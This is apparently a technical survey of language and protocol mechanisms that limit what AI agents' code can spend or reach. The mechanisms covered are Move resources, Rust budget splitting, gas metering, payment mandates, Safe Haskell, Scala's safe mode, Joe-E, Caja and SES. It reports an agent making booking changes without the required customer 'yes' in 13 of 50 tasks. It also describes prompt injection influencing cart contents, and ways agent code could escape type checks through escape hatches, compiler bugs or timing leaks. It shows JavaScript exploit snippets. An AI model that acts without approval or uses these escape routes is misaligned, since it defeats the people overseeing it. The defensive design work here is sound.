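Programs on the Ethereum blockchain often record customers' money as integers in a table, and the programmer has to update each integer exactly once per payment. In the DAO attack, a payment ran the attacker's code before the program had reduced the attacker's balance, so that code could request another payment from the same balance. The attacker stole more than $60 million. In the Move language, a withdrawal uses up the customer's credit, so there is nothing left to withdraw a second time.

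Blackshear and colleagues prove that the resources at the end of a run are the ones from the start, plus those created, minus those destroyed. The theorem does not cover the number stored inside each coin, so a reviewer must also read the coin module's few functions to establish that no money appears from nowhere, but need not read the programs that use them. Move's virtual machine enforces the rules on compiled code, so the result does not depend on a compiler.

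The right to withdraw from an account can also be a resource, and its owner can restrict it to payments to approved recipients or payments made after a certain date.

In current Move, a type must declare whether programs may copy, discard or store its values. The Move Book calls a value that allows none of these a "Hot Potato". A developer could use one to ensure that the log records every payment, which the invoice program's declarations don't guarantee. If `pay` returned a Hot Potato that only the logging function accepted, a program that skipped the log would not compile.

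### Splitting 100 euros between two agents

Khan applied the same idea to agents' running costs, using Rust, whose ownership rules make values affine. Suppose a main agent has a budget of 100 euros and starts two sub-agents. In simplified form, the code is:

```rust
let (first, second) = budget.split(60, 40)?;
start_agent(first);
start_agent(second);
budget.spend(10);       // rejected: split used up the budget
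```

The compiler rejects the last line because `split` consumed the original budget. It also rejects any attempt to copy a budget. It does not check that 60 and 40 add up to 100 or that an agent stays within its share; the program checks both with ordinary arithmetic as it runs. If the first agent spends 45 euros, `merge` can combine the remaining 15 with another budget.

A library can do all of this at run time, but its author has to anticipate each mistake. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −50 would have raised the parent's budget from 100 to 150. Khan's budgets are unsigned integers, which cannot be negative.

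Khan tested what the types add when three sub-agents spend at the same time. Each sub-agent made one call to a model, which cost 23 units (a unit was a thousandth of a US cent). As a precaution, the program required 31 units to be available before each call.

| Version | Budget | Calls completed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
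| Python, shared budget, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any recorded its spending, so each found enough money. A lock makes each agent check the budget and reserve its share in one step. The Rust compiler rejected three translations of the faulty Python program, so the types prevented a mistake that a careful programmer would also have avoided. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

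Splitting the budget also has a drawback. With a budget of 60, each sub-agent got 20 units and could do nothing, while the locked version completed one call. Khan wrote the faulty program as a minimal example and set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs amount to little more than one observation, though the mechanism is clear enough without them.

None of the 21 projects in Khan's collection uses Rust. The protection also applies only within the program. A sub-agent that runs in another process, or one that holds the provider's API key, can spend money without using its budget object.

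### Working out a bound before the run

A compiler can sometimes calculate the most a program could spend. The effect sets described earlier cannot count payments. A *graded monad* can, because it replaces the sets with numbers and their union with addition. *Categorical Models of Amortized Cost* (2026) traces its use for costs to work by Danielsson in 2008. Pure code has cost 0, an operation called `tick` adds a stated cost, and a sequence costs the sum of its steps, so two payments count as 2. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) proves the corresponding soundness theorem:

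k ≤ b ≤ r

Here k is the actual cost of a run, b is the bound that the compiler calculated and r is the budget.

The invoice program's cost depends on how many invoices are in the folder, so a single number isn't enough. *Automatic amortized resource analysis*, which Hofmann and Jost introduced, can derive a formula instead. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) explains that the method treats data as carrying prepaid credit, called *potential*, which the code uses up as it incurs costs. In the type `L^q(Invoice)`, each invoice in a list carries q units, so a list of n invoices carries q·n.

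This function pays every invoice in a list and counts the payments:

```
payAll []            = ()
payAll (inv :: rest) = tick 1; pay inv; payAll rest
```

Let p be any extra potential that each call needs at the start. If the list is empty, the function spends nothing. Otherwise it removes the first invoice, which releases q units. The available p + q must cover one tick and leave p for the next call:

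p + q ≥ 1 + p, so q ≥ 1.

The compiler passes these inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest values that satisfy them. Here those are q = 1 and p = 0, which give a bound of n payments. Potential cannot be freely duplicated, so a program that ran `payAll` twice on the same list would need two units per invoice, and a reviewer would see a bound of 2n.

A bound in euros requires the library to limit each payment. If `pay` rejects anything over 50 euros, the developer can write `tick 50`, and the bound becomes 50n euros for n invoices. After reading a folder of 12 invoices, the program could compare 600 euros with its budget before paying anyone. The bound may be much too high, since it counts every invoice at the maximum. Its accuracy also depends on someone putting the ticks in the right places.

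Chu and colleagues extended the analysis to exceptions and effect handlers, as long as each handler resumes the program at most once. They tested it on 20 Standard ML programs, 14 of which existing techniques could not analyze, and found tight bounds with little extra overhead. No such analysis can succeed for every program, and the test programs were ordinary benchmarks, not agents' scripts. Zhou and colleagues mention linear types, graded types and amortized analysis as possible extensions to their agent system but have not built them.

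### Gas and fuel

A meter needs no analysis in advance, because it counts while the program runs. Ethereum's meter measures computation in units called *gas*. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and a price per unit, and must be able to pay for the whole limit. Before each instruction, the virtual machine subtracts the gas that instruction uses from the remaining gas. If too little remains, it stops and reverts every change the transaction made, but the sender still pays for the entire limit. If the program finishes, the sender pays only for the gas used.

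The table follows a small program that stores one number in a new location, under the costs of Ethereum's 2021 Berlin upgrade:

| Step | Cost | Left from 43,000 | Left from 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the transaction | 21,000 | 22,000 | 29,000 |
| Load the number | 3 | 21,997 | 28,997 |
| Load the location | 3 | 21,994 | 28,994 |
| Store the number | 22,100 | Not enough | 6,894 |

With the lower limit, the program fails because it is 106 units short, and it stores nothing. At a price of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, the sender still pays 0.00043 ether. With the higher limit, the program succeeds and the sender doesn't pay for the 6,894 unused units.

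Gas caps the fee for running a program but not the money the program sends. A plain transfer uses 21,000 gas whether it moves one ether or a thousand. Move's virtual machine has a similar meter, so a Move program needs both gas to limit computation and coins to limit payments.

Some WebAssembly runtimes offer a meter called *fuel*, which is not part of the WebAssembly standard. In Wasmtime, one such runtime, most instructions use one unit, and the program stops with an error when the fuel runs out. This protects the host from endless loops, but Wasmtime does not undo what the program has already done, so completed payments would stand. A host could also deduct fuel for each payment, for example one unit per cent, but it would then have to keep the payment allowance separate from the computing allowance.

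Ethereum can revert a payment in its own currency because it stores account balances in the same database as everything else a program changes. But reverting a program on a blockchain or in a local runtime cannot recall a bank transfer or cancel a charge from a model provider.

### Charges that arrive after the call

Gas also works because every instruction has a known cost. The price of a model call depends on how much text the model writes, which nobody knows beforehand. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks budgets between actions, so one long call can exceed the limit before the next check. Stopping a call midway would require support from the model provider.

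Several agent frameworks limit the number of steps rather than the amount spent. In Khan's tests, such limits let spending reach 1,395% of the intended cap because the model wrote long answers. Khan's library reserves a high estimate of the cost before each call, refuses the call if the budget can't cover that estimate, and returns the unused amount afterward. The default estimate is typically four to six times the actual cost, so the library may refuse calls that the agent could afford. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brings the estimate close to the actual cost but adds one to two seconds per call.

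In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, Khan set a cap of $0.05 for 40 tasks. The library allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. This approach is less reliable for reasoning models, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

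A lost connection can also make it unclear whether money was spent. Suppose the invoice program asks the bank to transfer 40 euros and never gets a reply. If the program returns the 40 euros to its budget but the transfer went through, it can overspend. If it keeps the money reserved but the transfer failed, the agent has 40 euros less to spend. To avoid overspending, Khan's library treats the reservation for a failed call as spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends budget splitting to systems in which processes crash and messages arrive twice, and includes uncertain outside charges in its accounting.

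### Signed mandates and wallet limits

Payment companies can enforce limits outside the agent's program, where the agent cannot change them. The simplest limit is a prepaid wallet, whose balance is the most an agent can lose. Khan describes a service called ATXP that rejects requests from an agent whose wallet is empty.

Other systems limit individual purchases. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in 2025, uses payment tokens that specify a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes three kinds:

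- An *Intent Mandate* records what the user wants.
- A *Cart Mandate* lists the details of the transaction.
- A *Payment Mandate* authorizes the transfer.

The signatures prevent anyone from changing a purchase after approval, but a prompt injection can still influence what the agent puts in the cart.

A signed record of approval is useful because agents do not always wait for approval. Sikaroudi tested customer-service agents on airline bookings, with simulated customers who told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". The agents' instructions required an explicit "yes" before any change. An agent based on GPT-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. When the software withheld the booking tools until the customer's message contained a "yes", this never happened, and the agent completed about as many tasks. But the software checked only for the word, so it would have accepted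 "yes, but not that one".

Unlike a linear token, a mandate is data that any recipient can copy, so no compiler can stop a second use. Whoever accepts mandates has to check that each one is unused and mark it as used in a single step, or two simultaneous requests may both succeed. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists reused mandates and simultaneous requests among the weaknesses that researchers have examined in AP2.

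There is little evidence about how AP2 performs in practice. When *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) evaluated it, no complete public deployment existed, and Google's published code covered only part of the protocol. The researchers built their own test system and showed that attacks could affect authorization within AP2, including attacks that began in an agent's exchanges with its tools or with other agents. They did not test whether card networks or banks would have stopped the resulting payments.

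A cap on the amount does not restrict who receives the money. A sub-agent with 60 euros can send all of it to a stranger without breaking any of the budget rules above, unless the payment token names the merchant or the right to withdraw works only for approved recipients.

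## Which language features let code escape the checks?

Haskell's `unsafePerformIO`, of type `IO a -> a`, carries out an action and returns the result as an ordinary value. A function `matches` of type `Invoice -> [Order] -> Bool` should be unable to upload anything, because its type doesn't contain `IO`, but if it uses `unsafePerformIO`, it can upload every invoice and still have the same type.

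An *escape hatch* is a feature that lets code bypass the type system's guarantees. Programmers need escape hatches to call C libraries, make code faster and write code that is safe for reasons the compiler cannot verify. A reviewer can rely on declared effects or capture sets only if untrusted code cannot use escape hatches.

### The assumptions that escape hatches break

Effect types and capture sets are useful only if types are accurate. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` can make them inaccurate, and so can an unchecked cast, which makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type. For example, a cast could relabel a Scala function that holds a network capability as pure.

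Capabilities also depend on encapsulation. The wrapper `payAcme` restricts payments only because other code cannot extract `account` from it. Reflection in some languages can expose an object's private members. Template Haskell, which runs Haskell code during compilation to generate more code, can reach constructors that a module keeps private, such as `MkInvoicing`. Native code, usually written in C, can read and change the program's memory directly.

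A static check is reliable only if it covers all the code that will run. A subprocess is a separate program that the type checker never examined, and it usually has all the user's rights. The same problem arises when a program loads compiled code at run time.

A *safe subset* is a version of a language without these features. Haskell and Scala each have one:

| Assumption | Features that break it | Haskell's safe subset | Scala's safe subset |
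|---|---|---|---|
| Types are accurate | Unchecked casts, `unsafePerformIO` | Bans them | Bans unchecked casts |
| Private parts stay private | Reflection, Template Haskell | Bans Template Haskell | Bans run-time reflection |
| Code cannot touch memory directly | Native code | Requires an `IO` type | Allows it only inside approved libraries |
| The check covers all code | Subprocesses, code loading | Requires an `IO` type | Allows them only inside approved libraries |

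Haskell's subset still lets code delete files or start other programs if `IO` appears in its type. For agents that write Haskell, Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the subset with a narrow type such as `BibIO`.

### Safe, Trustworthy and Unsafe modules

Haskell's subset is called Safe Haskell, and Haskell's main compiler, GHC, has included it since version 7.2. A ban on every library that uses an unsafe feature would be too strict. As Terei, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Haskell*, explain, some Haskell abstractions are built from unsafe features, and the compiler cannot guarantee that they are safe. Users have to trust them, so Safe Haskell keeps track of whom they are trusting. The guide GHC's *Safe Haskell* describes three classes of module:

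| Class | Who vouches for it | Features it may use | Can Safe code import it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The compiler | The safe subset | Yes |
| Trustworthy | Its author | Almost all | Yes, subject to the user's settings |
| Unsafe | Nobody | All | No |

Suppose an agent's invoice program and the `Invoicing` library it imports are both Safe, and the library imports a Trustworthy module that calls the bank's C code. GHC checks the program and the library, but for the bank module it relies on the author's claim that no caller can misuse the module's public functions. A reviewer has to examine the bank module but can leave the rest to the compiler.

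By default, the author of any package can label a module Trustworthy, including someone who has tampered with `matches`. The `-fpackage-trust` flag makes GHC accept the label only from packages the user has approved. GHC's developers left it off by default because, with it on, the same package would compile on one machine and fail on another, depending on which packages each user had approved. Anyone compiling an agent's code should turn the flag on. They should also request the safe subset on the command line, because that setting overrides anything the agent writes in the source file.

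Compiling code can itself be dangerous, because some GHC options run other programs before type checking finishes. GHC's guide recommends compiling untrusted code in a sandbox.

Safe Haskell nearly disappeared in 2021. Eisenberg (2021) asked Haskell users in *Safe Haskell?* whether anyone relied on it. He wrote that it required hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code in GHC, and that it was unclear which of its guarantees GHC provided. He cited a known bug that let Safe code treat a value of one type as any other. After reading the replies, he decided that Safe Haskell needed renovation as part of a larger security overhaul. In his follow-up message, he compared it to a "slightly-crumbling earthen rampart" along two sides of a camp and said he did not plan to lead the renovation.

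GHC's developers still maintain Safe Haskell. The current guide has no deprecation notice, and GHC works out the safety class of unlabelled modules whenever it compiles them. In May 2026, *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible* (Jeltsch, 2026) moved five standard library modules from Trustworthy to Safe. The compiler now checks these modules, so users no longer have to rely on the developers' claim that they are safe.

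### Scala's safe mode

Scala's subset is newer and was designed with agents in mind. According to the software company VirtusLab, it was available only in nightly builds of the compiler in spring 2026. Odersky and colleagues list six restrictions on code in safe mode:

1. It cannot use unchecked type casts or unchecked pattern matches.
2. It cannot use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around capture checking.
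3. It cannot use `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off some of the compiler's checks.
4. It cannot use run-time reflection.
5. It must compile with capture checking, including tracking of changes to mutable data, and with *explicit nulls*, so that a type shows whether a value may be missing.
6. It can use global objects and functions only if their own implementations are safe.

The bans on casts and reflection prevent code from removing a capability from a type. The rule about global objects is necessary because an ordinary Java function for opening a file has no capability in its type, so capture checking alone would not catch it. Even Scala's global print functions are unavailable. The rule does not apply to objects that the agent's code receives as parameters. If a developer passes the code an `account` object, that object can come from any module, and the developer decides which methods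 it has.

### A cache that the compiler cannot approve

Some library code is safe although it breaks these rules. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores the results of a pure function to avoid computing them again. For a function that tests invoices, it could look like this:

```scala
@assumeSafe
class CachedTest(test: Invoice -> Boolean):
  @untrackedCaptures
  private val seen = HashMap[Invoice, Boolean]()
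  def apply(inv: Invoice) =
    seen.getOrElseUpdate(inv, test(inv))
```

Safe mode would normally reject the cache because each new invoice changes the map `seen`, which is a side effect. But a caller gets the same answer with or without the cache. The annotation `@untrackedCaptures` leaves the map out of the capture set, and `@assumeSafe` makes the class available to code in safe mode.

Whoever writes the class now has to prove that the map holds only results of earlier calls and that `test` always returns the same answer for the same invoice, because the compiler can't. If they forgot to make `seen` private, two supposedly pure functions could use it to pass messages to each other, and the compiler would not detect it.

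An agent cannot use `@assumeSafe` in its own code. VirtusLab explains that otherwise the agent could annotate whatever it wanted to run. Library authors can also use `@rejectSafe` to hide selected parts of an approved library from code in safe mode.

### How common is unsafe code?

Rust offers the best evidence on how often programmers need an escape hatch. Its compiler normally guarantees memory safety, but code in a block marked `unsafe` can use raw memory addresses and call C functions. (Rust has no effect types, so even safe Rust code can delete files.)

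*Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the keyword `unsafe` in less than 30% of Rust libraries, but more than half of the libraries either contained unsafe code or called it through other libraries. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* (2024) reported that, of some 127,000 packages, about 19% used the keyword and about 34% directly called another package that did. Most of the unsafe code called existing libraries in other languages, such as C.

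These figures count packages, so a package with one unsafe line counts the same as one with ten thousand. They also understate how much programs depend on unsafe code, because Rust's standard library uses it to implement basic features such as growable lists. Judging by these figures, agents could write most new code in a safe subset of the language, but the libraries that code depends on will nearly always contain unsafe code that a person has to check.

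### Proving that safe and unsafe code fit together

Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) showed in *RustBelt* how to carry out such checks as mathematical proofs. An ordinary soundness proof covers only code that follows the typing rules, which unsafe code does not. RustBelt therefore defines what each type promises about a value's behavior, regardless of how the programmer wrote the code. Write ⊢ e : τ if the typing rules accept e at type τ, and ⊨ e : τ if e actually behaves as τ promises. The argument has three parts:

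- If ⊢ e : τ, then ⊨ e : τ. Code that passes the type checker keeps its promises.
- For each library with unsafe code, someone proves ⊨ e : τ by hand.
- If every part of a program keeps its promises, the whole program has no memory errors and no data races (conflicting simultaneous accesses to the same memory).

A library needs only one proof, which then covers every safe program that uses it. Jung and colleagues proved the result for a simplified version of Rust and for several important libraries, including locks and shared pointers, and checked the proofs by computer. In the process, they found a bug in the standard library's lock that allowed data races in safe code. Many programmers had relied on that library, so wide use is weak evidence that a trusted library is safe.

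Odersky and colleagues cite RustBelt as evidence that a similar proof is possible for `@assumeSafe`. Researchers have produced computer-checked proofs for Scala's basic capture checking, but no one has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

### Bugs in the compiler

Proofs about a language do not cover mistakes in its compiler. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs* (2025) describes a bug that made Rust's compiler accept a program it should have rejected. The program could use memory after releasing it, without any `unsafe` block.

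Some bugs of this kind stay open for years. According to the Rust Project's *Project Zero* page, simple fixes would also break valid programs, so the developers first have to extend the compiler. Part of that work is a new *trait solver*, the component that decides which function to run when several types implement the same operation. *Rust's next-generation trait solver* (Alden, 2026) reports that the rewrite should fix a handful of soundness bugs. The new solver became the default in Rust's nightly builds in August 2026, after nearly four years of work. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) calls it the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release. RustBelt's simplified language left out traits, so its proofs could not have exposed bugs in this component.

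Zhou and colleagues prove that any property a language's type system enforces still holds when programs can call agents that write more code. Their proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary program that queries a model, type-checks the answer and runs it. The result holds only if the language is sound, so it does not cover cases where the compiler wrongly accepts an agent's program.

Programmers rarely trigger such bugs by accident, because the code involved is usually strange. But Bertram Felgenhauer pointed out in the 2021 Haskell discussion that Safe Haskell turns these bugs into potential security problems. An attacker who controls an agent can write such code on purpose and submit one program after another until the compiler accepts an unsafe one.

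### What an exception can reveal

Suppose an agent's program may run pure functions on confidential invoices but must not see their contents. One of these functions could throw an exception with an invoice's text in the error message. The exception would skip the rest of the calculation and carry the text to code that can send email.

Safe mode still permits exceptions, because almost any code can cause one, for example by dividing by zero or running out of memory. Odersky and colleagues contain them at run time by having agent functions return a `Try`, a standard Scala type that holds either a result or the exception that prevented it. The exception becomes an ordinary value, which the library can keep confidential like any other result. The compiler also prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities. Scala implements early returns, loop exits and continuations as exceptions, so `Try` contains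 them too.

### Leaks through timing and endless loops

A pure function can also leak a secret through timing, for example by returning at once if an invoice is above 10,000 euros and a second later otherwise. Anyone who can time the program then learns whether the invoice is above that amount, even though the function has no effects and its result stays confidential. The guarantees given by Odersky and colleagues do not cover such leaks. Even the invoice cache can leak information this way, because a stored answer comes back faster, which reveals that someone has already tested that invoice.

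A function that sometimes never finishes has the same effect. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program that produces output as it runs can reveal a whole secret this way. But if the program does one thing at a time, this is about as slow as guessing the secret, so a four-digit PIN is at risk but a random 128-bit key is not.

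That is less reassuring for agents, because they run many programs. If each run reveals a different bit of a 128-bit key, 128 runs reveal the whole key. A developer can limit the number of runs, or return every result after the same fixed delay and treat slower runs as failures. Failures still reveal something unless the agent can't tell them from successes. Koka's `div` label marks functions that may loop forever, but it doesn't record how long a function takes.

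### Commands outside the language

When a program starts an external command, the program's types don't restrict what that command does. Odersky and colleagues' library lets an agent run only commands on an approved list, so the guarantee depends on which commands are on the list. They recommend approving only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox for critical systems.

Safe commands are hard to choose. For example, `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs code from the project's build files. If the agent can edit those files, approving `sbt` lets it run any program it writes. A reviewer therefore has to consider the list of commands together with the files the agent can change.

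### Is there less to trust than with a sandbox?

An operating-system sandbox relies on the kernel and the tool that sets the limits. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025, though much of that is drivers that any one computer never loads. Type checking relies on the compiler, the runtime and the approved libraries, and it still needs the kernel to work correctly. By a simple count, type checking relies on more components.

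But the count does not show how much of the software an attacker can reach. Code in an ordinary sandbox can send requests directly to the kernel, and a bug in how the kernel handles any of them could let the code escape. Code in Scala's safe mode can reach the kernel only through the runtime and approved libraries. The reusable part of Odersky and colleagues' library is about 1,000 lines, which one person could review. However, the agent writes the source code that the compiler reads, so a mistake anywhere in the type checker may be enough to let the agent's code escape. Move and WebAssembly reduce this risk by checking compiled code instead.

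A sandbox limits the damage if an agent gets a bad program past the type checker. But the program could still misuse the payment library, because that library needs the bank connection and runs in the same process. A developer can protect the library by moving it into a separate process that checks each payment request, much as Android does with its system services.

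## Can JavaScript and Java be made capability-safe?

Haskell and Scala have safe subsets that their own developers added. For Java and JavaScript, other programmers have tried to do the same by forbidding or replacing the features that give code rights nobody passed to it. Both languages are memory safe, so code can't make up a reference to an object. The difficulty is that code can reach some things without being handed a reference to them.

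### What stands in the way

In JavaScript, all code on a page or in a server process normally shares the same built-in objects, and any of it can change them. Suppose that `matches` looks for an order with `orders.includes(invoice.order)`. Any package in the program can run this line:

```js
Array.prototype.includes = () => true;
```

Every list now appears to contain everything, so every invoice matches an order. The attacker needs no reference to `matches` or to the orders.

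The global scope also holds powerful functions such as `fetch`, which sends network requests. A package can still get `fetch` when that name is hidden from it, because every function links to a constructor that turns text into code that runs in the global scope. For example, `(() => {}).constructor("return fetch")()` returns `fetch`.

JavaScript objects don't keep secrets well either. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *Caja*, describe a trick that works like this:

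```js
function Wallet(note) { this.pin_ = "4929"; this.note = note; }
new Wallet(function () { return this.pin_; }).note()    // "4929"
```

The caller supplies a function as the wallet's note and then calls it as a method on the wallet. JavaScript sets `this` to the wallet, so the function can read the PIN.

Java protects private fields better than JavaScript does, but its reflection library can switch that protection off, and native methods can do anything. Static fields, which belong to a class rather than to any one object, act as global variables. The standard library is a larger problem, because any code can use `new File("/work/payroll")` to read, change or delete that file unless the operating system or Java's Security Manager blocks it.

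### Joe-E's verifier

Joe-E is a subset of Java in which none of this works. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, describe a verifier that reads each source file and either accepts it or reports an error. It never changes the code, so accepted programs run on the ordinary Java compiler and runtime. Its rules are simple enough for a programmer to predict the outcome:

- Code cannot define native methods or use reflection to reach private fields.
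- Static fields must be final and hold only immutable data.
- Exceptions must be immutable, so that they can't carry a capability to whoever catches them.
- Code cannot define finalizers, which Java runs before it discards an object.
- Code cannot catch serious errors such as running out of memory, or use `finally` blocks, which run even after such an error.

The last two rules block less obvious attacks. A payment class might reject amounts over 50 euros in its constructor, but a malicious subclass could use a finalizer to recover the rejected, half-built object. If a program runs out of memory after taking money from one purse but before adding it to another, an attacker who can catch the error can continue with incorrect balances.

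The benefit for a reviewer shows in a small class, adapted here from one by Mettler and colleagues:

```java
public final class PaymentLog {
    private final StringBuilder content = new StringBuilder();
    public void append(String line) { content.append(line); }
}
```

In Joe-E, a reviewer can tell from these lines alone that no other code can erase an entry. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the whole program to check that none of it uses reflection on the log.

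### Taming the library

To remove ambient authority from Java's library, the Joe-E team listed the constructors, methods and fields that code may use, a process they call *taming*. The constructor that turns a path into a `File` is not on the list, so code can use a file only if it receives a `File` object.

Even then, some methods grant too much access. `getParentFile()` returns the folder above, so a program given one invoice could call it repeatedly to reach the root of the disk. One `File` constructor takes a folder and a name and returns the file inside, which is how a capability for a folder ought to work. But if the folder is `null`, Java treats the name as a full path, so the program can reach any file on the machine. Joe-E bans this constructor and supplies a replacement that first checks for `null`.

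A single unsafe method allowed by mistake can defeat the protection. A security review of a browser written in E found that E's list of allowed methods included several unsafe ones, and Mettler and colleagues think they may have made similar mistakes. They see the need for taming as a substantial weakness of their approach. They also kept their list small, which limits what programs can do without further taming.

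They tested Joe-E on two programs. One was an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, which they converted from Java. The other was Waterken, a web server that uses a single Java process to run applications from people who don't trust one another. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java.

Waterken saves an application's data after each request, but saving fails if application code keeps a reference to an object and changes it later. The server therefore accepts only request code of an immutable type, which can't keep such a reference. The verifier checks that the type is immutable, so a reviewer of the storage code doesn't have to read the code that calls it. The verifier doesn't check the 4,000 lines of Java, so they need a full review.

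The evidence that Joe-E makes review easier comes from its designers' own experience, partly with a server that one of them had worked on. They did not compare reviewers of Joe-E code with reviewers of Java code. They also warn that most programmers would need training and that most existing Java code would not pass the verifier.

### How Caja rewrote scripts

Google's Caja project had to accept code from people who had never heard of capabilities. Websites wanted to include small programs by outsiders, such as a weather display, without giving them control of the page. In the 2008 design, a tool that its authors called the "cajoler" rejected a few features, including `eval` and `with`, and rewrote the rest of the script. Any name that the script used but didn't define became a property of an object supplied by the website:

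```
upload(invoice.text)    →    imports.upload(invoice.text)
```

The call failed if the website had not put `upload` into `imports`. The tool also inserted runtime checks, for example to stop the script from changing frozen objects. The wallet trick failed because a function that mentioned `this` could run only as a method of the object it belonged to.

Caja spread quickly. In December 2008, Ben Laurie, one of its designers, said that Yahoo's adoption had suddenly given it 275 million users (quoted in Willison, *Posts tagged caja*). According to *Google Caja*, an account by a member of the team, Google used it to confine users' scripts in Google Apps Script. Google told developers of gadgets, small programs embedded in web pages, that their gadgets would "probably work right away" with Caja.

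Later versions of Caja relied more on features that browsers had since gained, such as `Object.freeze`, which came out of the Caja team's work with the JavaScript standards committee. The team had deprecated the cajoler by February 2014, according to a reply to Lenz (2014) in *Dropping JsonML support in the Closure Compiler*.

### The holes in Caja

New language features caused some of the worst failures. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, reported that browsers had added the `import` expression and asynchronous functions, which both created new ways to run text as code. Caja didn't recognize them, so a script could escape the sandbox completely. The team went back to parsing and rewriting every script so that only syntax Caja understood could run.

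Other flaws were in the code around the language:

- The wrapper for a Google library function did not check its arguments well enough, so scripts could call functions on the host page, as Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*, explained.
- Caja renamed forbidden HTML elements to make them harmless, but Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, reported that a browser could then read their text as markup that Caja had never filtered.
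- A bug in Firefox let scripts add properties to objects that Caja had closed to additions. Mozilla (2015) fixed it in the browser, which Caja's own developers could not have done.

Speed was a drawback too. In *Can Caja still be used in production?*, Bombach (2016) asked about using Caja for the German newspaper site welt.de, where students were writing widgets that might appear on the front page. Kevin Reid of the Caja team replied that iframes (separate pages embedded in the main one) were much lighter, and that Caja would be too slow for games. Bombach objected that iframes made pages sluggish and that exchanging data with them was awkward.

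Google ended all work on Caja, including security fixes, on January 31, 2021. Google said the project had not kept up with research on web security and that its own engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. Software that still contained Caja stayed exposed. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-32798* reports that opening a malicious file in Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool, could run code on the victim's computer because Jupyter used an old version of Caja to clean its input.

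### Freezing the built-ins

Hardened JavaScript, also known as SES, continues Caja's work without rewriting scripts. The library on npm's *SES* page adds three functions to the language. `lockdown()` freezes the built-in objects, so the line that replaced `includes` fails. It also swaps the constructor that every function links to for a dummy that only throws errors. `harden()` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. A `Compartment` runs code with its own global scope, which contains no `fetch` or other access to the outside world unless the compartment's creator adds it. These additions are called *endowments*.

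Here a plug-in that matches invoices needs to look up orders on one server:

```js
import 'ses';
lockdown();

const getOrder = harden(async (id) => {
  const text = String(id);
  if (!/^[0-9]+$/.test(text)) throw Error('invalid order number');
  const reply = await fetch(`https://orders.example/orders/${text}`);
  return reply.text();
});

const plugin = new Compartment({
  globals: { getOrder },
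  __options__: true,
});
const matches = plugin.evaluate(pluginCode);
```

The plug-in can request an order by number and nothing else. `getOrder` must be written carefully, though. Without the call to `String`, a plug-in could pass an object that turns into `42` when the function checks it and into `../payroll` when the function builds the address. The function also returns the reply's text instead of the reply object, because `lockdown()` freezes JavaScript's own built-ins but not the browser's. With the reply object, the plug-in could replace the methods that all replies share.

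Compartments also leave out the clock and the random number generator because programs could use them to pass signals. Removing the clock also makes it harder for a plug-in to measure the timing leaks described earlier.

### Wallets and packages

In production, Agoric uses this library to run smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that runs as a browser extension, uses it for plug-ins. OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps* describes three layers of protection around each plug-in: an iframe, a set of package policies and SES, so a flaw in SES alone would not give a plug-in control of the wallet.

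The package policies come from LavaMoat, a set of tools built on SES. Most JavaScript packages expect `fetch` in the global scope, and nobody is going to rewrite them all to accept capabilities as arguments. According to Endo, the project that maintains SES, LavaMoat identifies what each package appears to need, records it in a policy that a developer can review, and enforces the policy while the program runs.

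*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) describes an attack that such policies should catch. The package `rate-map` only converts numbers from one range to another, but a compromised version used the file system and sabotaged another package. A policy based on the old version would have blocked this, but one generated from the compromised version would have allowed it.

Their own tool, NodeShield, gives each package up to seven broad permissions, such as `network` or `file-system`. They call these capabilities, but each is a kind of permission, not an object. NodeShield stopped 66 of 67 known attacks and added less than a millisecond per request on servers. On average, developers had to review fewer than one permission per package update. These results suggest that package policies are practical, although they don't measure LavaMoat.

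### Cost, compatibility and the standard

According to Endo, most libraries for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, work under SES unmodified. The exceptions are *shims*, which add missing features by changing the built-ins, and `lockdown()` prevents such changes.

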